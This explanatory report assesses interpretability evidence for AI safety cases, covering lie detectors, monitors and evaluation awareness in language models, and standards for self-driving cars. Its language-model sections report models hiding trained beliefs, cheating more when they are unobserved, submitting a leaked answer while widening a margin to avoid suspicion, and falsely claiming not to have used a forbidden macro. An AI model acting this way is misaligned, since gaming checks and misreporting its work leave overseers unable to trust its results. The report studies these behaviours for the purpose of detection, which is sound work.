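These rates come from models that researchers prompted to lie. Assessors worry more about a model that has learned during training to hide something. Researchers imitate this by training models to conceal a behaviour, but such a model may have learned only to repeat a false sentence, without representing it as false. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of these models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A detector may therefore fail on such a model because the model isn't lying.

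The researchers trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals a hidden belief. Some of these models treat the user as female. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, one of them reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine form. When asked directly whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, and then does so. The researchers also asked about things the model had no hidden belief about, such as the user's hair colour. The model is then telling the truth when it denies knowing, so a detector can't succeed by flagging every denial.

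They compared four detectors:

- Apollo's detector
- a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated follow-up questions
- a new linear detector that reads the activations after the question "Did you lie?"
- a language model that judges the written reasoning

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers prompted the original models to lie, the first three detectors had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, the "Did you lie?" detector scored 0.65, and the other two scored 0.52 and 0.50. The judge of written reasoning scored 0.82, but this comparison favours it because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning.

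Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to detect prompted lies better in the more capable models. However, they transferred poorly from prompted lies to lies that models were trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues conclude that these detectors may help in a wider audit, but can't support a claim such as "the model does not believe it has this goal, with at least 95 percent probability".

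An internal detector should also be compared with simpler methods. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) studied hallucinations, false statements that a model produces without any instruction to deceive. In every model with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations about as well as its activations did, or better. Changing the activations to correct the answers failed in all seven models tested. Activations can still be useful when a system has to raise a warning before the model writes anything, because there is no output to examine yet.

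### Detecting harmful requests

Under a familiar rule, the model must refuse a request if it is harmful. While the model processes a request, a detector can evaluate whether it is harmful. This adds little computation because the model already has to compute the activations that the detector uses. If a layer has 10,000 activations per token, a linear detector needs about 10,000 multiplications per token, while a separate language model with a billion parameters would need about a billion.

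*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's language models, describes how researchers turned concept detectors from diagnostic tools into safety monitors. It cites work in which the detectors identified high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read text.

A detector can miss a short harmful passage in a long conversation, much as it can miss a small limb in a large photograph. If 20 of 20,000 tokens reveal a harmful purpose, averaging the activations gives those tokens only a thousandth of the weight. Using the highest token score avoids this, but then one stray high score can raise a false alarm. Newer designs use a moving average to smooth the score over successive tokens, or an attention mechanism that learns how much weight to give each token. An assessor should therefore ask for detection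 and false-alarm rates at the conversation lengths that occur in operation.

### Sparse autoencoders as a source of concepts

All these detectors need someone to choose the concept and collect examples. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of features from unlabelled activations. It approximates a list of activations $a$ as

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i(a)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a fixed list of numbers, each $d_i$ is a direction and $f_i(a)$ is the strength of that feature. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features are active at once. A person or another model then names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

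Decomposing a model into features can reveal a concept that nobody had thought to look for, but the name given to a feature is only a guess about what it represents. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature that seemed to mean "God" but might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no clear connection. Different teams that decomposed the same model got different features, and using the features for tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods. Li and colleagues found that tiny changes to a text can alter which features are active, which is another reason for caution.

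For a requirement stated in advance, a detector trained on labelled examples is therefore usually the better choice. Nanda (2025), who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes a related argument for simple methods in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He cites an experiment on Claude Sonnet in which adding a vector to the activations worked better than more complex techniques.

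Researchers may not always need an autoencoder to find readable units. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons in large language models represent one central concept. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. An engineer would still have to test whether such a neuron responds reliably enough to stand for a concept in a rule.

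### Building concepts into the model

A developer could also give a language model a concept layer, as in a concept bottleneck model. But no list of concepts covers everything a general-purpose model has to write about, so a practical design needs a second path for information the concepts don't capture.

The second path weakens the guarantee. Suppose the layer has an output for "this request is harmful" and a rule makes the model refuse whenever that output is high. If the output is wrongly low, the model can comply, even if the second path contains enough information to recognise the harm. An assessor could train another detector on the second path to check whether it also contains the concept.

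### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a tool at Anthropic that describes activations in ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer $V$ receives the activations for one token and writes a short text. The reconstructor $R$ receives only that text and tries to recover the activations. Training reduces the average error

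$$\|a - R(V(a))\|^2$$

The text has to carry information about the activations, but the reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the text is true or readable. The researchers first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries, which gave the verbalizer a readable style. They then checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The finished tools accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

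An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The researchers would have been unlikely to build a concept detector for this problem, because they would have had to think of the concept in advance.

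However, the descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that was not in the passage. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the passage by reading it, but they could not check claims about what the model believes in this way. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing those with other methods.

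They also compared the text tool with sparse autoencoders in an audit. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent then had to find the underlying cause. With the text tool, the agent could find it without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any setting. The autoencoders had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them. The text tool did not significantly increase the number of habits found.

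### Does the model recognise a test?

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Developers can check the model's output for signs that it has recognised the test, but a model may represent "this is a test" internally without any sign of it in the output.

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's safety tests, was the company's first to use tools that examine a model's internal mechanisms. According to Hua, who has run similar experiments, features related to evaluations were active more often as training progressed. Suppressing them made the model mention tests less often and sometimes increased its rate of misaligned responses, which go against its developer's intentions. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports an increase in this rate from 0 to 8 percent. For Claude Haiku 4.5,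 Anthropic withheld the full results of three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail. The model had often said that it was being tested, and in a passage Willison quotes, the company says it does not trust those results to represent real behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their text tool can measure unspoken recognition. They sampled 50 tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as "aware" if the description of any one of them referred to a test. No one can observe the model's belief directly, so they changed the conditions in ways that should affect it:

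- They compared tests with real use. The tool flagged 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5 percent of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test.
- They strengthened or weakened the model's representation of being tested. The tool's readings rose or fell accordingly.
- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The readings fell or stayed the same, though some of the differences were within the noise.

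These results support using the tool to compare evaluations, but the percentages are not reliable as absolute rates. When 50 tokens are checked per response, a false positive rate of one token in a thousand would wrongly flag about 5 percent of responses. The tool also misses cases. In a blackmail scenario, the model mentioned the test more often than the tool detected it, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage.

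### Suppressing the representation

Anthropic used the text tool to measure how often Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026, recognised a test, and then tested how that recognition affected its behaviour. For the measurement, researchers excluded audit conversations that mentioned a test from the outset. Of the model's remaining turns, 83.0 percent showed no sign of recognising a test, 9.4 percent were ambiguous and 7.6 percent showed recognition, most of it unspoken. The tool found recognition in seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, or 0.3 percent. A linear detector trained on prompts with and without phrases like "this is a test" was noisy and agreed only weakly with the text tool.

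For the second step, the researchers built three vectors from pairs of similar prompts. One represented being tested, another being monitored, and the third behaving differently when observed. Each vector is the difference between the activations for the two kinds of prompt. During the audits, they subtracted it in every layer $\ell$:

$$a'_\ell = a_\ell - 0.1\, v_\ell$$

The vectors were scaled so that a factor of 1 matched the typical length of the activations in the middle layer. Factors above about 0.1 produced strange text. The control was to subtract vectors made from unrelated sentence pairs, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

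Subtracting the three test-related vectors made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. The clearest change was that the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Effects on deception were small, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with a vector subtracted, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without intervention. Anthropic cautions that the experiment used an early version of the model and slightly different scenarios from the main audit.

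The experiment supports the claim that these representations affect behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in real use. Subtracting a fixed vector can push the activations past the point at which the model represents no test. The vectors may also contain other concepts. If safety tests often involve dangerous requests, subtracting "this is a test" could also weaken "this request is harmful", which would itself increase cooperation with misuse. An assessor could check for this by running a harmful-request detector before and after the intervention, and by asking the altered model to classify requests.

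Later measurements suggest that recognition has become more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge found internal signs of recognition linked to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of its audit conversations, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. These figures can't be compared with the 7.6 percent for Mythos Preview, which is a share of turns and doesn't require a link to a choice. cheema's main objection is that the card gives little or no estimate of how recognition changes behaviour, so a reader can't tell how far to adjust the test results.

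A simple behavioural test can provide some of that information. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Claude Fable 5.2 at the start of one task that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The share of attempts in which it cheated fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same sentence made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent). The result comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

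Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the result partly depends on what a model infers the test is measuring. Developers therefore can't correct test results by assuming real behaviour is always worse.

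### Investigations and production monitors

Internal evidence can also help explain a model's past behavior. During one task, Claude Mythos Preview was not supposed to read database records that contained the answer, but its overly broad search returned them. It submitted the leaked value without disclosing the leak, and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic found no worrying features active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it retrieved the records by accident. Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features related to avoiding suspicion became active when the model chose the margin.

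In this case, the written reasoning already revealed the attempt to avoid suspicion, so the internal evidence mainly helped to distinguish the accident from the concealment. In another case, the only evidence was internal. The model used a macro, a forbidden kind of script, and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The text tool described this line as a trick to mislead an automated checker, though nothing in the model's own text mentioned one. Anthropic did not test whether the internal representation caused the model to add the line.

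Such cases also show the limits of a rule about what a model represents. According to the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5, the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and Anthropic concludes from its internal analyses that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Improving the model's recognition of wrongdoing would not by itself prevent such actions, but a monitor can use that recognition as a warning sign. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to get a better score, and describes detectors that use it to monitor models in real time.

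In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic now gives more weight to such uses. His team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work, but has shifted towards research that can help safety work within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes problems harder to catch by reading text. Tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

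## What an assessor can and cannot conclude

An assessor who receives a rule's test score, a proof and a monitor's alarm rate still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to drive. The decision depends on how each piece of evidence relates to a hazard, and a safety case sets out these relationships.

### How a safety case is built

Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal, and a parallelogram below it holds the strategy for dividing that goal into smaller ones. The division continues until each goal is narrow enough for a piece of evidence, shown as a circle, to support directly. Other symbols record the context in which a goal applies and the assumptions behind it. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) cites version 3 of the GSN standard, from 2021.

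The context stated in a safety case can severely restrict the claim the case supports. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that accepts instructions in ordinary language. They analysed what could go wrong in nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing, and turned the results into goals, for example that the model rejects dangerous instructions. Their top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the context specifies that the model runs in the driving simulator CARLA, so the argument doesn't support any claim about real roads.

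*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping the risk argument separate from the confidence argument. The risk argument explains how the design keeps a hazard from causing harm. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust the steps of the risk argument, and connects to them at marked places called assurance claim points. Concept evidence needs both arguments. The result "the network reported a person near every detected limb" belongs in the risk argument, while tests showing that the "leg" detector responds to legs belong in the confidence argument. Without those tests, the assessor has no reason to believe the result.

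### Where concept evidence fits

Burton and Herd proposed a general argument for networks trained on labelled examples, which Costa de Araujo and colleagues used as the basis for their traffic-sign study. Its top goal is that the machine-learning system satisfies its safety requirements within a defined context. The argument assumes that engineers have made sound assumptions about the possible inputs and the surrounding system, and have dealt with hardware faults separately. Its strategy is to show that developers identified the system's weaknesses and minimised or mitigated them. Five goals divide up this work, and concept evidence can contribute to each:

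| Goal | Possible concept evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is adequate | Rules over named concepts, checked for contradictions | Whether the rules cover the hazard |
| The training and test data are sufficient | Counts of concept combinations, such as legs without a visible torso | Combinations that nobody listed |
| The design deals with performance weaknesses | Inspection results, or a concept bottleneck | Whether the network reasons the same way on unfamiliar images |
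| Tests show the required performance | Rule tests, searches for violations, proofs | Cases that the detectors miss |
| Developers detect and mitigate weaknesses in operation | A runtime monitor | Errors that the monitor and the network share |

Schwalbe and six colleagues proposed a different template in 2020, which starts from the ways a network can fail. As Schwalbe summarises in her thesis, a network may generalise poorly, for instance because it has fitted its training images too closely. It may lack robustness, so that a small change to an image reverses its answer. Or its internal logic may be wrong, for example if it detects a leg but does not connect it to a person.

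Concept evidence mainly addresses errors of internal logic. Without a concept detector, an assessor can still find poor generalisation through ordinary accuracy tests and a lack of robustness through attacks on the output. When Schwalbe matched the template against existing methods, she found a shortage of quantitative ways to verify requirements that come from human knowledge, such as the limbs rule.

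The three types of error can overlap. A pedestrian missed in low sun may count as both a generalisation error, if the training data had few such scenes, and a logic error, if the network registered the legs. An assessor should therefore use the template to look for missing evidence, not to assign each failure to a single cause. Errors in the requirement itself fall under Burton and Herd's first goal, so the two structures complement each other.

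### An argument for the limbs rule

A small safety argument for the limbs rule could look like this, with limits chosen only for illustration:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits a partly hidden pedestrian because the camera network reported nobody |
| Top goal | When a pedestrian's limb is visible, the network fails to report a person there in at most 0.1% of encounters |
| Context | City streets in daylight, speeds up to 50 km/h, pedestrians within 40 metres, written instructions that define "limb" |
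| Strategy | Consider the limbs that the detectors find separately from those they miss |
| Goal A | The network reports a person near the limbs that the detectors find |
| Evidence for A | A test of the rule on recorded encounters |
| Goal B | The detectors find nearly all visible limbs, including those of people the network misses |
| Evidence for B | Encounters that people labelled without seeing the detectors' output |
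| Assumptions | The recorded encounters resemble those in operation, and the labels are correct |

The published experiments on the limbs rule do not support goal B, because the researchers did not count the limbs that the detectors missed on people the network also missed. An assessor would have to ask for that count.

Even if the developer supported both goals, the argument would cover only part of the hazard. A pedestrian behind a car may show only a hat or an umbrella, and when a child stands in front of an adult, the network can satisfy the rule and still miss the child. Each case needs its own branch of the argument. Another branch has to show that the car responds safely when the network misses someone, which requires evidence about braking, other sensors and the runtime monitor.

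### What each kind of evidence can support

A defeater is a fact that would leave a claim unsupported even though the evidence for it is genuine. For each kind of evidence, the table gives the strongest claim the evidence can support, the assumptions behind that claim, and a typical defeater.

| Evidence | Strongest claim | Assumptions | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The network used this concept on the images examined | The detector reads the named concept, and edited activations resemble real ones | Removing a random direction has the same effect |
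| Test score | Violations are rarer than a stated rate in cases like those tested | The cases are independent, representative and correctly labelled | The detector left out the difficult cases |
| Failed attack | This search found no violation from these starting images | The search is able to find violations that exist | Another method or starting point finds one |
| Proof | No input in the stated region breaks the formula | The detector, the region and the verifier are sound | Real inputs fall outside the region, or the detector misses the concept |
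| Runtime monitor | A stated share of violations raises an alarm in time to act | Conditions resemble those in the monitor's tests | Fog hides the person from the network and the monitor alike |
| Built-in concepts | The output follows from the named concepts by a rule that someone has checked | The model rounds its concept values and has no second path | "Octagonal" responds to any stop sign |

When an attack finds no violations, the developer can plant some to test whether it would find them. For example, they can retrain a copy of the network to ignore legs in one kind of scene and see whether the attack finds the fault. If it doesn't, its failure to find violations in the real network is only weak evidence that there are none.

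An inspection, a rule test, a proof and a monitor can all depend on the same "leg" detector, though a developer may present them as confirming one another. If that detector responds to trousers on a clothes rack and misses bare legs, all four results are affected. An assessor should note which results share a detector, a layer or a set of labels, and count results as independent support only if they share none of these. An outcome test with human labels is valuable because it can contradict all the detector-based results.

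### What 3,000 tests without a violation show

Suppose a developer tests the limbs rule on 3,000 encounters in which the detectors found a limb, and the network reported a person every time. Let $p$ be the probability of a violation in such an encounter. If the encounters are independent and representative, the probability of seeing no violations is $(1-p)^{3000}$. At a violation rate of 0.1 percent, this is

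$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

At any higher rate, a test without violations would be even less likely. The developer can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1 percent. More generally, $n$ cases without a violation give an upper bound of about $3/n$.

This bound applies only to encounters in which the detectors found a limb. Suppose they find 60 percent of visible limbs and never respond where there is none. The 3,000 encounters then come from about 5,000 in which a limb was visible. In the other 2,000, the rule held because its condition was false, and the test contains no information about whether the network reported anyone. In the worst case, it missed every one of those people. With $r$ for the detectors' recall, the share of true cases they find, the worst-case violation rate over all true cases is

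$$r \times 0.1\% + (1-r) \times 100\% = 0.6 \times 0.1\% + 0.4 \times 100\% \approx 40\%.$$

The network probably does better than this, but it may do worse than it does on people whose limbs were detected, because glare or distance can affect both the network and its detectors. If the network missed 10 percent of the people whose limbs went undetected, the overall miss rate could be about 4 percent, or 40 times the figure from the test.

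The table shows how much better recall or independent labels would help. In every case, the test found no violations.

| Test | Upper bound over all true cases |
|---|---|
| 3,000 detected cases, recall 60% | 40% |
| 3,000 detected cases, recall 90% | 10% |
| 3,000 detected cases, recall 99% | 1.1% |
| 3,000 detected cases, recall 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 300 cases labelled by people | 1% |
| 3,000 cases labelled by people | 0.1% |

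The developer also has to establish the detectors' recall. To show that it is at least 99 percent, they need about 300 human-labelled encounters in which the detectors miss nobody. If the network also reports a person in all 300, the same encounters already show that its violation rate is at most 1 percent, so the 3,000 cases chosen by the detectors add almost nothing to the claim. Detectors are more useful for finding rare scenes among millions of unlabelled images, and for raising alarms on the road, where nobody supplies labels.

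The people who label the images must not use the output of the detectors or the network to choose them, or they may leave out the same difficult cases that the detectors or the network miss. The test cases also have to be new. If the developer retrains the network after finding a violation, they can't repeat the same 3,000 cases and claim the original bound, because the network has been adapted to those cases. With one violation in 3,000 new cases, the upper bound is about 0.16 percent.

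*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) discusses two assumptions behind such calculations: that the cases are independent and that the pattern of use stays constant. Zhao and colleagues expect dependence between successive cases to matter little when failures are rare, but they call for more research. Dependence is extreme in video. At ten frames a second, 3,000 frames last five minutes and may show only 30 different pedestrians. If the frames of one pedestrian nearly always succeed or fail together, the bound is about 10 percent, not the 0.1 percent that 3,000 independent frames would give. Zhao and colleagues regard changes in the pattern of use as a major challenge. A bound from city streets in summer may not hold in winter, when coats cover arms and legs.

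Zhao and colleagues also describe a way to combine a test with earlier evidence. Before the test, the assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some small value $\epsilon$. The calculation then assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with that statement. For this statement, the assessor's confidence after $n$ cases without a failure that the rate is at most $p$ is at least

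$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

With $n = 3{,}000$, $\epsilon$ = 0.01 percent and $p$ = 0.1 percent, an assessor who starts with 50 percent confidence ends with at least 94 percent, and one who starts with 10 percent ends with at least 62 percent. Inspection results and proofs could help justify a higher starting confidence $\theta$, but an assessor cannot read its value directly from an inspection report and should therefore repeat the calculation with a sceptical value.

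### What the standards for road vehicles require

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles and requires a safety case. It does not cover nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. A network that runs as its developers built it can still overlook a pedestrian, so carmakers also need ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise from the limits of a function. Costa de Araujo and colleagues explain that, under ISO 21448, the developer has to argue that inadequate outputs from a network will not lead to hazardous behaviour.

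The published edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018 and that of ISO 21448 from 2022. A third edition of ISO 26262 is under way, and a draft of Part 10, the guideline volume, entered a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL expected the new edition in 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics it needs to cover.

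ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is the document most relevant to concept evidence. It adapts and extends both standards for AI. It states that AI applications are too varied, and change too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or product. It instead gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project, with an example in an annex. It does not cover hazard analysis. The 2024 edition is still current, but ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026.

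ISO/PAS 8800 comes closer to naming concept-based evidence than the two older standards do. ISO's draft of August 2024 lists "interpretable latent features" and saliency maps among measures for training. Latent features are what a network encodes in its activations, so concept detectors would be a natural way to examine them. But the list is in an informative annex, which gives guidance rather than requirements. A developer can cite it to justify using concept analysis, but not to prove that such analysis is sufficient.

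In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) derived 19 criteria for what explanations must contain from the three ISO documents and AMLAS, a process for assuring machine learning developed at the University of York. For hazard identification, for example, they read ISO/PAS 8800 as requiring a directed chain from a triggering condition through an AI error to hazardous behaviour. SHAP, a common explanation method, returns a ranked list of influential features instead, so it cannot meet this requirement however good the list is.

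They scored six kinds of explanation, none of them based on concepts. Only structural causal models, which represent causes and effects as a directed graph, failed none of the criteria. By the same reasoning, a concept detector alone would fail the criterion for a causal chain, since it shows only that a concept is present. Removing a concept and measuring the change in the output comes closer, because it intervenes on the network. This can show that the network used the concept "leg", but not that fog caused the network to miss the pedestrian.

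The criteria depend on the researchers' interpretation. They read "causal" in a strict technical sense and acknowledge that other readings would favour particular methods less. They also scored the methods themselves. Their experiment shows that producing the right type of output is not enough. They altered 1,996 driving clips with seven disturbances, such as fog, darkness and blur. The fitted causal model linked only three of the disturbances to changes in the car's path, but a simple comparison of clean and altered clips found effects for all seven.

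AMLAS divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. As with ISO/PAS 8800, the developer must already have safety requirements for the whole system. Concept rules fit into the second stage, where engineers translate system requirements into requirements for the network, and rule tests fit into verification. AMLAS lets the developer choose what evidence to use. Runtime monitors have a clearer place in the standards. Yang and Wang argue that their monitor can serve as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262, and that its log of violations supports the continuous monitoring that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for.

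### Other rules and guidance

EASA, the European aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its machine learning guidance in March 2024. Applicants have to document how they prepared the data, trained the model and verified it, which EASA calls learning assurance. The guidance also separates explanations for developers and accident investigators from explanations for people operating the system. Concept analysis suits the first group better, because a pilot has little time to examine internal readings. EASA does not prescribe it for either group. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on more detailed specifications.

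The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. These requirements do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes rules under the existing approval laws for those products. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including large language models, have to evaluate and adversarially test them. None of these provisions requires concept-based evidence.

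*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Act's definition of an AI system as so broad that it could include any sufficiently complex rule-based program. ISO/PAS 8800 uses a narrower definition, which excludes models completely determined by human knowledge. An assessor should therefore check which parts of a car each document covers.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, a general specification on explainability, appeared in 2025. BSI's *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025) presents it as guidance for making AI decisions understandable to people. ISO/IEC (2025) covers methods including explanations added after training (broadly, attached detectors) and components that are interpretable by design (broadly, concept bottlenecks). The specification can help a developer describe a method, but it doesn't set a pass mark for a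 safety case.

Numerical targets may come from a new project that China is leading with the United States. The project aims to turn general principles of AI safety in cars into measurable limits, according to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026). Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, cites a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving. Engineers would then have to divide that limit among the AI subsystems.

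A car that meets five partly hidden pedestrians an hour has 50,000 such encounters in 10,000 hours. If every miss counted as a failure and misses could use the whole failure allowance, the violation rate could be at most one in 50,000, or 0.002 percent. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take 150,000 independent encounters without a violation, 50 times as many as in the example. The camera network's actual requirement could be looser, because another sensor may detect the pedestrian, or stricter, because other subsystems need part of the allowance.

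### Whether safety evidence has to include interpretability

Costa de Araujo and colleagues argue for interpretable evidence because what people specify for a network differs from what they intend it to do. Precision and recall measure how often the network gives the right answer on a test set, but not what it has learned. An engineer who examines the network's concepts may notice that it relies on street lights, which the test results don't show.

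Serious accidents are rare, which is another reason to look inside the network. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. By the $3/n$ rule, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher. A software update can invalidate that record. Developers therefore need evidence that they can collect before release and that helps them predict behaviour in untested situations.

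Those who prefer to judge the whole system reply that a readable network is neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe car. Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty arises because no developer can completely describe the open world. A conventional program has to handle the same unpredictable traffic. They also stress that safety is a property of the system, so a network's performance figures mean little until someone relates them to how the vehicle behaves. A car with radar and a low speed limit might tolerate camera errors that would be fatal in another car.

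Zhao and colleagues also think that evidence about a network's behaviour near a single input is not enough to support a claim about the whole system. They base their argument on failure rates and operating data, and leave interpretability to be developed later. Some regulators also focus on behaviour. Motorpage's *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей* reports that a Chinese standard taking effect in July 2027 will require automated cars to be as safe as an attentive, skilled driver. Independent organisations will check this on test tracks, on roads and in simulation.

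Supporters of outcome tests acknowledge that these tests depend on conditions resembling those in operation. System safeguards are not fully independent, because a difficult situation can cause both a main channel and its backup to fail, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Concept analysis can help with both problems by showing which scenes to add to a test or which conditions make two channels fail together.

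The case for requiring interpretable evidence is weaker than the case for using it. To justify a requirement, its supporters would need to show that networks with better concept results make fewer dangerous errors. The evidence for this is thin, and the figures in Schwalbe's thesis do not clearly support it. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, even though nobody fully understands how. Likewise, if a carmaker has thousands of independently labelled encounters, effective backup sensors and careful monitoring in operation, an assessor has no good reason to reject the system solely because nobody has examined its concepts.

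The case for internal evidence is stronger for large language models, because adding cases to an outcome test does not help if the model can detect that it is being tested. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, list evidence about a model's internal mechanisms as one of seven families of evidence for safety cases, alongside others such as experiments, expert judgement and field data. They also warn that nobody can yet interpret the mechanisms of large networks in causal terms, so arguments that depend on understanding each component don't fully apply. The lie detectors tested so far are too unreliable to support a claim that a model isn't hiding anything. For these models, interpretability may be necessary for a convincing safety case but not good enough to provide one.

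### Questions to put to a developer

An assessor can ask these questions about almost any result that depends on a concept detector:

- Which hazard does this rule address, and which causes of that hazard does it leave out?
- Who wrote the labelling instructions, and how do they treat wheelchairs, prostheses and limbs hidden by clothing?
- How many true cases does each detector find, counted separately for people the network missed and for fog, darkness and glare?
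- How often does each detector respond when the concept is absent but its usual surroundings are present?
- In how many independent cases did the rule's condition apply, and how many different people, places and recordings do they include?
- Which of the results would still stand if the "leg" detector turned out to be wrong?
- If you say that the network uses a concept, what happened when you removed the concept, and what happened when you removed a random direction instead?
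- If a search found no violations, did it find the ones you planted?
- If you proved the rule, which region does the proof cover, how often do real inputs leave it, and what share of the true cases does the detector miss?
- When the monitor raises an alarm, how often is it right, and what does the car do?
- Which of these checks did you repeat after the last change to the network?
- What result would have stopped you from releasing the system, and did you write it down before the test?
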